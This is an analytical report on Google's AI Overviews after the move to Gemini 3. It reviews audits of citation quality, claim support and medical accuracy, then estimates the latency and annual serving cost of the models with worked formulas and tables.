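The same audit also tested phrasing. AI Overviews appeared for 86.2% of 1,000 questions and 76.5% of keyword versions of the same questions, so phrasing alone made a difference of about 10 percentage points. Xu and colleagues found a much larger gap between questions and other searches, which probably reflects what people wanted to know as well as how they asked.

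For the medical questions, Google returned an AI Overview 96.4% of the time.

### How good were the cited sources?

Xu and colleagues scored websites with PC1, a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. PC1 rates whole websites rather than individual pages, and it covered only 60.4% of the links in AI Overviews and 48.6% of those in ordinary results.

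Whether AI Overviews had better sources depended on how far down the page the comparison went:

| Ordinary results included | Average score, AI Overview sources | Average score, ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The sources cited in AI Overviews compared well with the full page of search results, partly because half of the page's links led to social media, video sites and forums, while 14.2% of the links in AI Overviews did. But many people look only at the first few results, which were slightly more credible than the sources AI Overviews cited.

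Agnoli and colleagues scored individual pages on six yes-or-no criteria from two established tools for judging health information. Four criteria, from the JAMA benchmarks, were whether the page names qualified authors, gives references, discloses interests and shows its date. The other two, from the HONcode code of conduct for health websites, were whether a qualified person or institution is responsible for the page and whether the page is presented as a supplement to seeing a doctor.

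AI Overview sources scored lower than the top five ordinary results on four of the six criteria. The largest difference was in qualified authority, which 59% of AI Overview sources had, compared with 64% of ordinary results. The next largest was in disclosure, at 32% compared with 35%. These differences are small, and the software that scored the pages agreed with human coders on only 84% of judgments.

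The medical audit by Agnoli and colleagues agrees fairly well with the audit by Xu and colleagues, although Agnoli and colleagues contrast the two. Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite more credible websites than the first page of results. But when they compared AI Overviews with only the top five results, as the medical audit did, they also found the AI Overview sources slightly less credible.

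### How many claims did the cited pages support?

Xu and colleagues used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split 7,491 AI Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and check each one against the cited pages. The pages clearly supported 84.6% of the claims and loosely supported another 4.4%. They did not mention 7.0%, disagreed with one another about 1.4% and contradicted 2.7%. For example, one AI Overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although its source said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

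The 11.0% rate of unsupported claims is probably an overestimate. The software did not read social media or video pages, which may have contained some of the missing evidence. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the AI Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and school closures caused further false alarms because the cited pages had changed by the time the software read them. A smaller problem works in the other direction. A hand check found that the software missed about 17% of the facts in the answers, so some claims were never checked.

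The medical audit found much weaker support for cited statements. Agnoli and colleagues checked them with HallOumi, the public version of Oumi's checking model, which classified only 47.1% as supported. One answer told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, advice that appeared on none of the cited pages.

HallOumi was stricter than people. In a check of 100 statements, it accepted 76.1% of those that people considered supported and rejected 90.9% of those that people considered unsupported. Correcting for both kinds of error gives:

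(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

The corrected estimate is therefore 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 69%. It is still far below 89%, but the two audits measured different things:

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One fact | A paragraph or bullet point |
| Pages checked | Every readable page cited anywhere in the answer | Only pages cited for that statement |
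| Requirement for support | At least loose support for the fact | Support for at least half of the factual sentences |
| Text without its own citation | Checked against all the cited pages | Left out and counted separately |
| Supported | 89.0% | 47.1%, or 56.7% after correction |

The difference between scoring facts and scoring sentences could alone account for much of the gap. If each fact has an 89% chance of support, independently of the others, a sentence containing three facts is fully supported only about 70% of the time (0.89³). Which pages each test checks also matters. A true statement with the wrong link fails the medical test but can pass the other one if the answer cites the right page elsewhere.

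The medical measure is closer to what readers find when they click the link beside a sentence to check it. It leaves out the 20.8% of all statements that made a factual claim without a citation.

Health as a topic doesn't explain the gap. Xu and colleagues found 94.8% support for health claims, the highest rate of any topic, though this was based on only 74 AI Overviews on trending searches. The questions in the medical audit were much more complicated, and support fell from 52.2% for the simplest to 46.3% for the most complex.

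Agnoli and colleagues also compare their 47.1% with Oumi's 67% and say both studies used the same checking model. But Oumi used HallOumi++ and counted individual claims.

### Did the medical answers meet doctors' criteria?

To measure accuracy and completeness directly, Agnoli and colleagues scored the answers against 41,180 criteria that doctors had written for HealthBench, with a median of 12 per question. Meeting a criterion added up to 10 points, or subtracted up to 10 if the criterion described a mistake. They used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each answer met each criterion. In a separate check, its judgments agreed with doctors' judgments slightly better than doctors agreed with one another.

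AI Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points and stated errors for the other 11%, or only about 5 of the 46 missing percentage points.

The completeness score is also harsh, because doctors wrote the criteria for chatbot conversations, in which answers tend to be longer. AI Overviews averaged 283 words, and a searcher may not want every caveat a doctor would like to see. Still, some omissions could be dangerous, and the low score suggests an AI Overview is a poor substitute for a full answer to a complicated medical question.

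For each of 2,065 questions, doctors had described at least one specific inaccurate or potentially harmful statement to avoid, and 22.2% of the AI Overviews on these questions contained one. One example is advising blood tests every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The rate can't be generalized to all health searches because it covers only questions where doctors had foreseen a particular error.

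The results for emergencies were better. Of 413 AI Overviews on questions that called for an emergency referral, 94.9% referred the person to care with suitable urgency, and about 21 did not.

The older audit, by Hu and colleagues, compared AI Overviews on pregnancy and baby-care questions with featured snippets, the passages that Google quotes from a web page near the top of its results. When both appeared, they were inconsistent about a third of the time. Direct contradictions, such as "safe" and "unsafe", made up only 1.8% of cases, and mismatched numbers were much more common. The audit did not grade accuracy, so an inconsistency shows that a reader could be confused, but not which answer was wrong.

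### Did better citations predict better answers?

In the medical audit, the accuracy and completeness of AI Overviews had almost no relationship to their support rate or the quality of their sources. Agnoli and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two rankings are unrelated. The correlation between an answer's support rate and its combined score for accuracy and completeness was 0.01. The correlation between source quality and the combined score was 0.10 with the HONcode criteria and −0.05 with the JAMA criteria. AI Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations.

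One explanation is that Gemini answered largely from what it had learned in training. Google's software might also have added some links after the model wrote the text. Or the cited pages may have lacked the advice doctors wanted.

The weak correlation may also come partly from noisy measurements, which push a correlation towards zero. There were only about four checkable statements per cited answer, and HallOumi misclassified roughly one in five statements in the hand check. The result is good evidence that readers cannot judge a medical answer by its citations, but much weaker evidence that retrieval makes no difference to what the model writes.

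### Why the audits cannot show what Gemini 3 changed

Each audit measures how AI Overviews performed on certain queries at a certain time. Comparing audits from before and after 27 January does not show the effect of the new model, because that requires knowing how the old model would have performed under the same conditions.

Hu and colleagues found advice to consult a health professional in only 11% of AI Overviews in April 2025, whereas the rate of suitable emergency referrals in September 2026 was 94.9%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the later one covers emergencies, while many of the earlier questions were about routine matters that don't require a doctor.

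Comparing studies can mislead even when their queries are similar. Grossman and colleagues found AI Overviews on 8.1% of trending queries before the switch, and Xu and colleagues found them on 13.7% afterwards. The difference could come from the new model, a change in Google's rules for showing AI Overviews, or different news events.

Hu and colleagues found 157 AI Overviews that were in the code of results pages but hidden from users. About 16% of these had low relevance to the query, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. This is strong evidence that Google sometimes generates an answer before deciding whether to show it. Visible answers could therefore improve because Google filters them more strictly, without any change in the model.

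Repeating the same searches later would help, but the sources would still change. When Xu and colleagues compared AI Overviews for the same query on different days, only 0.24% of pairs cited exactly the same pages. On average, 15.7% of the pages cited by either answer appeared in both, or about two shared links if each answer cited eight.

### A test that would isolate the model

A fair test would give both models the same queries and the same retrieved pages. Google could run it in these steps:

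1. Draw a sample of real searches, with extra medical and other difficult questions, and include searches for which Google would normally hide the answer.
2. Retrieve pages once for each search and save the exact text and instructions that the model would receive.
3. Have the customised Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models each answer several times from that saved material.
4. Mix up the answers and have judges grade them without knowing which model wrote which. The judges should check correctness, completeness and support from the saved text separately, and record how many claims each answer contains.
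5. Compare the two models question by question.

Testing both models on the same questions also makes a difference between them easier to detect. Suppose the old model is right on 85% of questions and the new one on 90%, with only the new model right on 10% and only the old one right on 5%. A paired test would need about 470 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A test with separate samples would need about 680 questions for each model.

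If the model helps write the extra searches in query fan-out, a new model may also change which pages Google finds, and a test that holds the pages fixed would miss this. Google could measure the effect by saving the pages retrieved with each model and having both models answer from both sets. Having them also answer without any pages would show how much each model relies on memory.

Outsiders could run an approximate version of this test with the public Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, as long as Google keeps the older model available. They would have to supply the pages themselves, because when Grossman and colleagues let the public Gemini 2.5 Flash search Google, its sources overlapped even less with those of AI Overviews than ordinary search results did. The test would compare the public models fairly, but the customised versions in Search might behave differently.

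## How does a reasoning model answer at the speed of a results page?

The model probably reasons very little before it writes. A Gemini 3 Flash model can write the text of a typical AI Overview in one or two seconds, but reasoning at length first would add several more. Google has confirmed that it speeds up AI Overviews with speculative decoding, and it probably uses other techniques too. No outsider appears to have published timings of AI Overviews, so it is unknown whether they became faster or slower after the switch to Gemini 3.

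### Where the time goes

The wait for an AI Overview has four main parts. Google's software retrieves pages, and then the model reads text from them, generates any reasoning tokens and writes the answer. As an approximation:

T = t(retrieve) + t(read) + (R + A) / v

Here *T* is the total time, *R* and *A* are the numbers of reasoning tokens and answer tokens, and *v* is the model's speed in tokens per second.

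In an invented example, retrieval and reading together take 0.4 seconds, and the model writes 250 answer tokens at 200 a second, which takes 1.25 seconds. The total is 1.65 seconds. If the model first generates 500 reasoning tokens at the same speed, the total rises by 2.5 seconds to 4.15 seconds.

Query fan-out doesn't have to slow retrieval much, because the searches run at the same time. Four searches of 0.2 seconds each finish in about 0.2 seconds, not 0.8. Search Engine Land reports that AI Overviews use FastSearch, the quicker retrieval system described in the antitrust ruling. If so, that would save more time.

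A model reads faster than it writes because it processes the whole input in parallel but writes one token at a time. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis sends test requests to the models that Google rents to developers. Its *Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Non-reasoning)* lists a wait of 0.89 seconds, including network delay, between a request of about 10,000 tokens and the first token of the reply. Writing 10,000 tokens at the measured speed of 212 a second would take 47 seconds.

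With reasoning switched on, the same model takes 5.67 seconds to return its first token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Reasoning)*. If reasoning accounts for all the added time, the model generated about 1,000 reasoning tokens.

These figures give a rough idea of how long an AI Overview would take on the public model. The medical answers that Agnoli and colleagues collected averaged 283 words, or roughly 350 tokens. Gemini 3 Flash would finish one in about 2.5 seconds without reasoning and 7.3 seconds with it, not counting retrieval. Google may well run its customised model faster than the public one, but an extra five seconds would be hard to accept on a results page. This delay is the best reason to think most AI Overviews involve little or no reasoning.

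### What streaming can hide

Streaming means sending each piece of text to the user as soon as the model has written it. In the invented example without reasoning, the first words could appear after 0.4 seconds, although the answer is not complete until 1.65 seconds. Most people read only a few words a second, much slower than a model that writes 200 tokens a second, so they barely notice the remaining 1.25 seconds.

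Streaming cannot hide the delay from reasoning in the same way, because the model has to finish reasoning before it writes the first visible word. With 500 reasoning tokens, the first words appear after 2.9 seconds at the earliest. A chatbot can fill the wait with a progress message or a summary of the reasoning, but on a results page, many people would already have started reading the links.

Google may not be able to stream every AI Overview. There is good evidence that it sometimes generates an answer before deciding whether to show it. If it checks the complete answer before deciding, the user has to wait for the model to finish writing before seeing any of it. Google could avoid this wait by checking only the retrieved pages, or only the opening of the answer.

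Users can't easily tell from the screen whether an answer is streaming, because Google could play a text animation over an answer that was already complete. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Testing AI Overview Rendering Animation* shows two such animations that Google has used, a slow test version and a much faster normal one.

### Smaller models and less reasoning

*Looking back at speculative decoding*, by Google researchers Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024), explains that a model has to read all its weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory for every token it generates. This can mean reading about a terabyte of data per word. Modern chips can perform hundreds of calculations for each byte they read, but text generation needs only a few. So reading from memory usually limits the speed, and a model with fewer weights can write faster on the same chips.

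Distillation can make a small model better than its size would suggest. Developers run a large model on a lot of text and record the probability it gives to each possible next token. They train the small model to produce similar probabilities.

For example, after the words "The most well known movie director is", a large model might give "Steven" a 70% chance and "Quentin" 30%. An ordinary training text would contain only one of the names. The small model learns from both probabilities, so it gets more information from each example. It may also copy the large model's mistakes. It has less room to store facts, but this matters less in an AI Overview, where the retrieved pages supply many of them.

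Distillation is a common way to build small models, but Google does not appear to have said whether it built the model in AI Overviews this way.

Google can also save time by limiting how much the model reasons. Developers who use Gemini 3 Flash can choose between several thinking levels. Even at the highest level, the model adjusts its reasoning to the task, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Flash*, which also reports that it uses 30% fewer tokens on average than Gemini 2.5 Pro on typical traffic. Google's *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* reports that at the lowest level, the model often outperforms earlier models set to "high". If this also holds for summarising web pages, Google could have switched to Gemini 3, reduced its reasoning and still improved the answers.

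Gemini 3 Flash performs worse when it reasons less. It scores 26 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index with reasoning and 18 without. But the index includes difficult science and programming tasks, and reducing reasoning probably has less effect on the quality of a short answer based on retrieved pages.

Google has not disclosed how much reasoning it allows in AI Overviews. It could set a low limit for most queries and a higher one for those its router classifies as hard. People with hard questions would then wait longer.

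### How speculative decoding works

Leviathan and colleagues state that speculative decoding makes AI Overviews faster without lowering quality, and that it remained "a significant part of the optimizations" in December 2024. That was almost a year before Gemini 3, but Google had little reason to drop a method that also reduces the number of machines it needs.

The method uses two models, a large one whose answer the user should get and a much smaller one that drafts ahead:

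1. The small model drafts the next few tokens, one after another.
2. The large model processes all the drafted tokens in a single pass and calculates how likely it would have been to write each one.
3. The software accepts the drafted tokens in order until it reaches one that it rejects.
4. It replaces the rejected token, discards everything after it and starts a new draft from there.

This saves time because many tokens are easy to predict. Leviathan and colleagues give the example of an answer that repeats a question about the square root of 7 before solving it. A small model can copy the "7" from the question, but producing 2.646 may require the large model. The large model reads its weights once to check several tokens, instead of reading them again for each token.

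The acceptance rule keeps the probability of each answer the same as if the large model had written alone. If the large model gives a drafted token probability *p* and the small model gives it *q*, the software accepts the token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is greater than *q*. Suppose the large model gives "Steven" 70% and "Quentin" 30%, while the small model gives them 90% and 10%. The software accepts seven-ninths of the "Steven" drafts, which is 70% of all drafts. It changes the remaining "Steven" drafts, 20% of the total, to "Quentin" and accepts all the "Quentin" drafts, which make up the other 10%. The final output is therefore 70% "Steven" and 30% "Quentin".

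The gain depends on how often the software accepts a draft. If it accepts each token with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, and the small model drafts four at a time, each pass of the large model produces on average:

(1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4 tokens

This count includes the token the large model adds at the end of each pass. The real speed-up is somewhat smaller because drafting also takes time. Red Hat's *How speculative decoding delivers faster LLM inference* (2026) gives a similar figure of three to five tokens per pass when the drafts are right. It contrasts the method with quantization, which compresses a model's weights and slightly reduces its accuracy.

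Leviathan and colleagues made a translation model with 11 billion weights about three times faster by pairing it with a model with 60 million. Summarization also got faster in their tests. The method should suit AI Overviews well, since they repeat many names, numbers and phrases from the retrieved text.

Google has since developed the method further. sysdesign-wiki's *A New Era of Innovation* (2026), a set of notes on a Google Research post, names two additions behind the speed of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Block verification checks a group of drafted tokens together rather than one at a time. Tree-structured drafting explores several possible continuations at once, so one wrong token is less likely to spoil the whole draft. Google also released draft models in spring 2026 that make its open Gemma 4 models up to three times as fast, according to Ars Technica's *Google's Gemma 4 AI models get 3x speed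 boost* (2026).

Google Research's *Speculative cascades* describes a method that sometimes keeps the small model's text even where the large model would have written something else. This reduces computation, but the answers can differ from the large model's. The paper tests the method on Gemma and on T5, an older family of Google models, and there is no evidence that Google uses it in Search.

### Stored answers, late loading and serving chips

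The fastest way to answer a repeated query is to store the first answer and show it again. If a stored answer takes 0.1 seconds and a new one takes 1.65, using stored answers for 40% of searches would cut the average wait from 1.65 to 1.03 seconds. The other 60% of searches would still take 1.65 seconds.

Stored answers go out of date, and a wrong one misleads everyone who receives it. Google has not said whether it stores AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues found that answers to the same query almost never cited exactly the same pages on different days. So if Google stores answers, it seems to replace most of them within a day, at least for trending searches.

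Google sells developers context caching, which stores input that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions. This can reduce the time the model spends processing input, but the model still has to write each answer.

Google can also send the links first and add the AI Overview when it is ready. This doesn't make the answer faster, but users can read the links while they wait.

Faster chips reduce the time a model spends reading, reasoning and writing. In April 2026, Google introduced the TPU 8i, a chip designed for serving. Pichai described it as "low-latency" and said it delivers 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation, though that figure doesn't measure speed. The chip also came too late to explain how Google handled the switch in January.

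| Technique | What it shortens | What Google has said about Search |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, faster model | Reading, reasoning and writing | It uses faster models for simpler questions |
| Distillation | Nothing directly, but makes a smaller model good enough | Nothing known |
| Limits on reasoning | Reasoning | Nothing known about AI Overviews |
| Speculative decoding | Reasoning and writing | It used this in AI Overviews in December 2024 |
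| Stored answers | All four parts | Nothing known |
| Links before the answer | The wait for something to read | Nothing known |
| Serving chips | Reading, reasoning and writing | Better hardware helped make AI answers cheaper |

### How fast were the models?

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) measured the model at 218 tokens a second in December 2025, 22% slower than the September version of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) measured Gemini 3 Pro at 128 tokens a second, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The later speeds in this table come from the firm's reviews in May, July and August 2026.

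| Model | Tokens per second | Seconds to write 250 answer tokens | Seconds to generate 500 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (September version) | About 280 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 128 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 218 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Over 280 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 304 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | About 340 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

If Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash in AI Overviews and changed nothing else, a 250-token answer would take only about a quarter of a second longer to generate. A change in the amount of reasoning could affect response time much more.

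In published measurements with reasoning on, Gemini 3 Flash starts answering sooner than the original Gemini 2.5 Flash. It takes 4.25 seconds to reach the first token of its answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. The older model takes 10.78 seconds, according to the firm's *Gemini 2.5 Flash (Reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. Dataconomy's *Gemini 2.5 Flash (Reasoning)* gives an earlier figure of 15.24 seconds for the older model, also well over twice the 5.67 seconds for Gemini 3 Flash.

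In the December review, Gemini 3 Flash used more than twice as many tokens as the September version of 2.5 Flash on a set of very difficult tests. Google says the model adjusts its reasoning to the task, so it could use more tokens on those tests and still use fewer on ordinary requests. The September version may also have reasoned less than the original 2.5 Flash.

Even at its low reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Pro took 3.89 seconds to produce its first token and then generated 118 tokens a second, according to Dataconomy's *Gemini 3 Pro Preview (low)*. At those speeds, a 250-token answer would take six seconds, compared with about two for Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. Subscribers whose complex questions went to Pro in January may therefore have waited noticeably longer for their AI Overviews, unless Google's customised version was much faster.

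Large models are still slower. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives about 57 tokens a second for Gemini 4 Carbon and 110 for the newer Neon.

Measured speeds also vary with the test. In the May review, Gemini 3.5 Flash was about 70% faster than Gemini 3 Flash, which implies roughly 165 tokens a second for the older model instead of 218. Artificial Analysis had changed its test prompts in March. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, it changed its definition of speed in November to include the wait for the first token, so the figures for Carbon and Neon are not directly comparable with those in the table.

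None of these tests measures Search. A company can process requests in batches, so that its chips read the model's weights once for several users. Smaller batches give each user a faster answer but require more chips. Google could use smaller batches for AI Overviews than for developers' requests, so the public speeds are only a rough guide to the speed of AI Overviews.

### Is Gemini 4 Hydrogen 2.5 times as fast?

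*Оновлення пошуку Google обіцяє кращі відповіді на найскладніші запитання* (Sizov, 2026) reports Google's claim that Gemini 4 Hydrogen completes tasks 2.5 times as fast as Gemini 3.8 Flash, its previous fast model. The figure refers to task completion time, not tokens per second, so the speedup could come from generating tokens faster, using fewer tokens or taking fewer steps.

Gemini 3.6 Flash took 1.3 minutes per task in the July review, compared with 2.7 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash, although its output speed was less than 10% higher. Most of the time saved must have come from using fewer tokens.

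Hydrogen may be different, because LeMagIT's *IA : Gemini 4 Hydrogen pèche (lui aussi) par gourmandise* (2026) criticises it for using too many tokens in its reasoning. Independent results in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* support the general claim that it is fast, ranking Hydrogen at low reasoning third for shortest time per task, just behind a model that needs 1.2 minutes. But tasks that take over a minute are very different from writing an AI Overview.

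Even if Hydrogen did all its own work 2.5 times as fast, retrieval would take just as long, so the total in the invented example with reasoning would fall from 4.15 seconds to 1.9, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Most users would see no difference, since Google uses Hydrogen only for the hardest questions in AI Overviews.

### What the 35% figure covers

Pichai (2026) said in *Q1 2026 earnings call* on 29 April 2026 that Google had reduced Search latency by more than 35% over the past five years, even while adding AI features to the results page. The figure is almost no help in judging the switch to Gemini 3, which had been the default in AI Overviews for only three months of that period. AI Overviews did not exist for the first three years. A steady fall of 35% over five years is about 8% a year, or 2% over three months.

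Pichai also did not define "Search latency". If Google measures the time until the links appear, and the AI Overview loads afterwards, the figure excludes the time the answer takes to load. If Google averages the load times of complete pages, searches without an AI Overview could hide a change. If AI Overviews appear on 13.7% of searches, as in Xu and colleagues' sample, a half-second delay in each would raise the overall average by less than 0.07 seconds.

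The statement is still good evidence that Google treats speed as a priority and had not let its new features slow Search down overall. In the next sentence, Pichai did give a figure for the period since the switch, but for cost rather than speed.

### How outsiders could time AI Overviews

An independent test would need to record when the links, the first words of the AI Overview and its last words appear. It should run the same searches from the same place over a similar connection, and report the slowest answers as well as the average.

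Such a test could also hint at how Google produces the answers. If a repeated search gets its AI Overview much sooner the second time, Google is probably storing answers. If hard questions form a separate, slower group, Google may be sending them to another model or allowing more reasoning, although slower retrieval could have the same effect.

Researchers can no longer run this test on the system that Gemini 3 replaced. But Oumi's software loaded the same searches in October 2025 and February 2026, and if it kept detailed timing logs, researchers might still be able to use them to check whether the answers became faster.

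## What would serving every AI Overview with Gemini 3 cost?

At the prices Google charges developers, using Gemini 3 Flash for every AI Overview would cost about $3.6 billion a year. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash would have cost about $2.4 billion, and Gemini 3 Pro about $14.5 billion. These are rough estimates, because Google publishes no cost per AI Overview. Google probably spends less, since its prices include a margin and the customised model in Search may be cheaper to run than the public one.

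### The formula and its inputs

The annual cost depends on how many answers Google generates and how many tokens each one uses:

Annual cost = N × s × (1 − k) × (I × a + O × b)

*N* is the number of Google searches a year, *s* is the share of them that show an AI Overview, and *k* is the share of those answers that Google reuses from storage. *I* and *O* are the numbers of input and output tokens per answer, and *a* and *b* are the prices per input and output token.

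A reasonable central case assumes that Google handles 5 trillion searches a year, shows an AI Overview on 25% of them and reuses no stored answers, so it generates 1.25 trillion answers a year. It also assumes that each answer uses 4,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, and that the model does no reasoning before answering.

The number of searches is the most certain of these inputs, but Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* mentions an outside estimate of 5.9 trillion, which would raise every result by 18%.

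The share of searches with an AI Overview is much less certain. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found an AI summary on 18% of searches by a panel of 900 American adults in March 2025. Xu and colleagues measured 13.7% on trending searches a year later. In July 2026, the marketing-data firms Similarweb and Semrush put the share at about 43% and 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). The central figure of 25% is almost twice the lowest of these figures and about half the highest.

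The July figures may be too high for a cost estimate. Semrush found that nearly 60% of the search phrases with AI Overviews had 100 or fewer searches a month. If a firm counts each phrase once, these rare phrases get more weight than they have in real traffic. But Similarweb's figure for the share grew from about 15% to 43%, so 25% may fit the start of 2026 better than the end.

The best evidence on output length is a count by Surfer, which sells search-marketing software. Surfer found an average of 157 words, or roughly 200 tokens, in 405,576 AI Overviews. The medical answers that Agnoli and colleagues collected were longer, at about 350 tokens. A figure of 300 tokens falls between the two and leaves some room for formatting and links.

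The input is harder to observe. In December 2025, Dan Petrovic of DEJAN AI studied 7,060 queries and concluded that Google's Gemini systems receive about 2,000 words of retrieved text per query, according to PPC Land. That is roughly 2,500 tokens. The central case adds 1,500 tokens for the query, Google's instructions to the model, and page titles and addresses. AI Overviews may have a different limit from the systems Petrovic studied. If Google passes the model little more than titles and snippets, the input could be under 2,000 tokens.

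### What Google charged developers

In December 2025, a month before the switch, Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro cost $2 and $12, according to The Decoder. Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 3 Flash for cost- and latency-sensitive AI applications* gives the same prices for Pro and higher ones for prompts over 200,000 tokens, though an AI Overview should never need a prompt that long. Willison lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at $0.30 and $2.50. Both Flash models still had these prices in March 2026. Google bills reasoning tokens at the output price.

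With Gemini 3 Flash, 4,000 input tokens cost $0.0020 and 300 output tokens cost $0.0009. One answer therefore costs $0.0029, and 1.25 trillion answers cost $3.6 billion. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of 1,000 answers | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.52 | $0.7 billion |
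| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.30 | $2.50 | $1.95 | $2.4 billion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $1.25 | $10.00 | $8.00 | $10.0 billion |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | $2.90 | $3.6 billion |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | $11.60 | $14.5 billion |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | $1.95 | $2.4 billion |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | $9.00 | $8.70 | $10.9 billion |

Gemini's Flash models vary widely in price. Gemini 3 Flash costs more than five times as much per answer as Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Gemini 3.5 Flash costs three times as much as Gemini 3 Flash. The gap between the last two was even wider in tests by Artificial Analysis, where Gemini 3.5 Flash cost 5.5 times as much to run, partly because it used more tokens, according to The Decoder.

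This makes it a little more likely that Google later moved ordinary AI Overviews to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead of Gemini 3.5 Flash. In October 2026, Google listed Flash-Lite at the same price as the old Gemini 2.5 Flash, so at list prices that move would have reversed the whole increase from the January switch.

### How much did the switch add?

If Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash and nothing else changed, the annual cost at list prices rose by about $1.2 billion, or 49%. Gemini 3 Flash's input price is two-thirds higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and its output price is a fifth higher. The total increase is closer to the input increase because the model processes far more text than it generates for each AI Overview, so input makes up 69% of the cost of an answer on Gemini 3 Flash.

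Willison notes Google's claim that Gemini 3 Flash may still end up cheaper than its predecessor despite the higher prices. That could happen if it needs fewer tokens, but in the central case, savings on output alone would not be enough. The input for one answer costs $0.0020 on Gemini 3 Flash, more than the $0.00195 that Gemini 2.5 Flash costs for input and output together.

The claim could hold if the older model reasoned before answering and the new one didn't. Reasoning costs $2.50 per million tokens on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a short piece of reasoning, about 380 tokens per answer, would have made the two models equally expensive. Google has not disclosed whether the older model reasoned at all.

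The $1.2 billion increase also depends on which model Google used before. If the custom Gemini 2.5 was closer to Pro, the switch would save $6.4 billion at list prices. If half the answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash and half from the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which cost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash, the increase was about $2.1 billion.

Under the new default, routing a tenth of all answers to Gemini 3 Pro would add about $1.1 billion a year, nearly as much as the change of default itself. Routing in January must have cost far less, because only subscribers' complex questions went to Pro.

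### Which assumptions matter most?

The choice of model makes the largest difference, since Pro costs four times as much per token as Flash. With Flash as the model, the share of searches that show an AI Overview matters most. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest of the central case alone:

| Changed assumption | Cost per year with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|
| None (central case) | $3.6 billion |
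| AI Overviews on 13.7% of searches | $2.0 billion |
| AI Overviews on 48% of searches | $7.0 billion |
| 100 output tokens | $2.9 billion |
| 500 output tokens | $4.4 billion |
| 500 reasoning tokens | $5.5 billion |
| 1,000 reasoning tokens | $7.4 billion |
| 2,000 input tokens | $2.4 billion |
| 8,000 input tokens | $6.1 billion |
| 40% of answers from storage | $2.2 billion |

The length of the visible answer affects the cost least. Pew Research Center found a median of 67 words in spring 2025, and the longest AI summary it found had 369 words. If every answer were that long, the annual cost would rise by only about $0.6 billion.

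The amount of reasoning could affect the cost nearly as much as the share. A thousand reasoning tokens cost $0.0030 on Gemini 3 Flash, slightly more than everything else in the answer. But the average answer probably uses far fewer, because so much reasoning would delay it.

Pro's annual cost would be even more sensitive to reasoning, rising from $14.5 billion to $22 billion with 500 reasoning tokens per answer.

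Storing answers could save a lot only if people repeat the same searches before the answers go out of date. A phrase with 100 searches a month comes up about three times a day. If Google replaced stored answers daily, it could generate an answer for the first search and reuse it for the other two. Storing answers would almost never help with a phrase searched ten times a month. Semrush found that most phrases with AI Overviews are this rare, which limits the savings, although the minority of popular phrases may account for most of the traffic.

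The cost estimate depends on the assumed input length. AI Overviews cited an average of 8.1 pages in Xu and colleagues' sample. If Google gave the model 1,000 tokens from each page, the input would be over 8,000 tokens and the cost above $6 billion. A longer input might make answers better supported, so Google may have good reason to pay for it.

Several assumptions can also be wrong at once. With a share of 13.7%, 2,000 input tokens, 100 output tokens and 40% of answers served from storage, the annual cost is $0.5 billion. With a share of 48%, 8,000 input tokens, 500 output tokens and 1,000 reasoning tokens, it is $20 billion. Neither combination is likely, and $2 billion to $8 billion at list prices seems the most reasonable guess.

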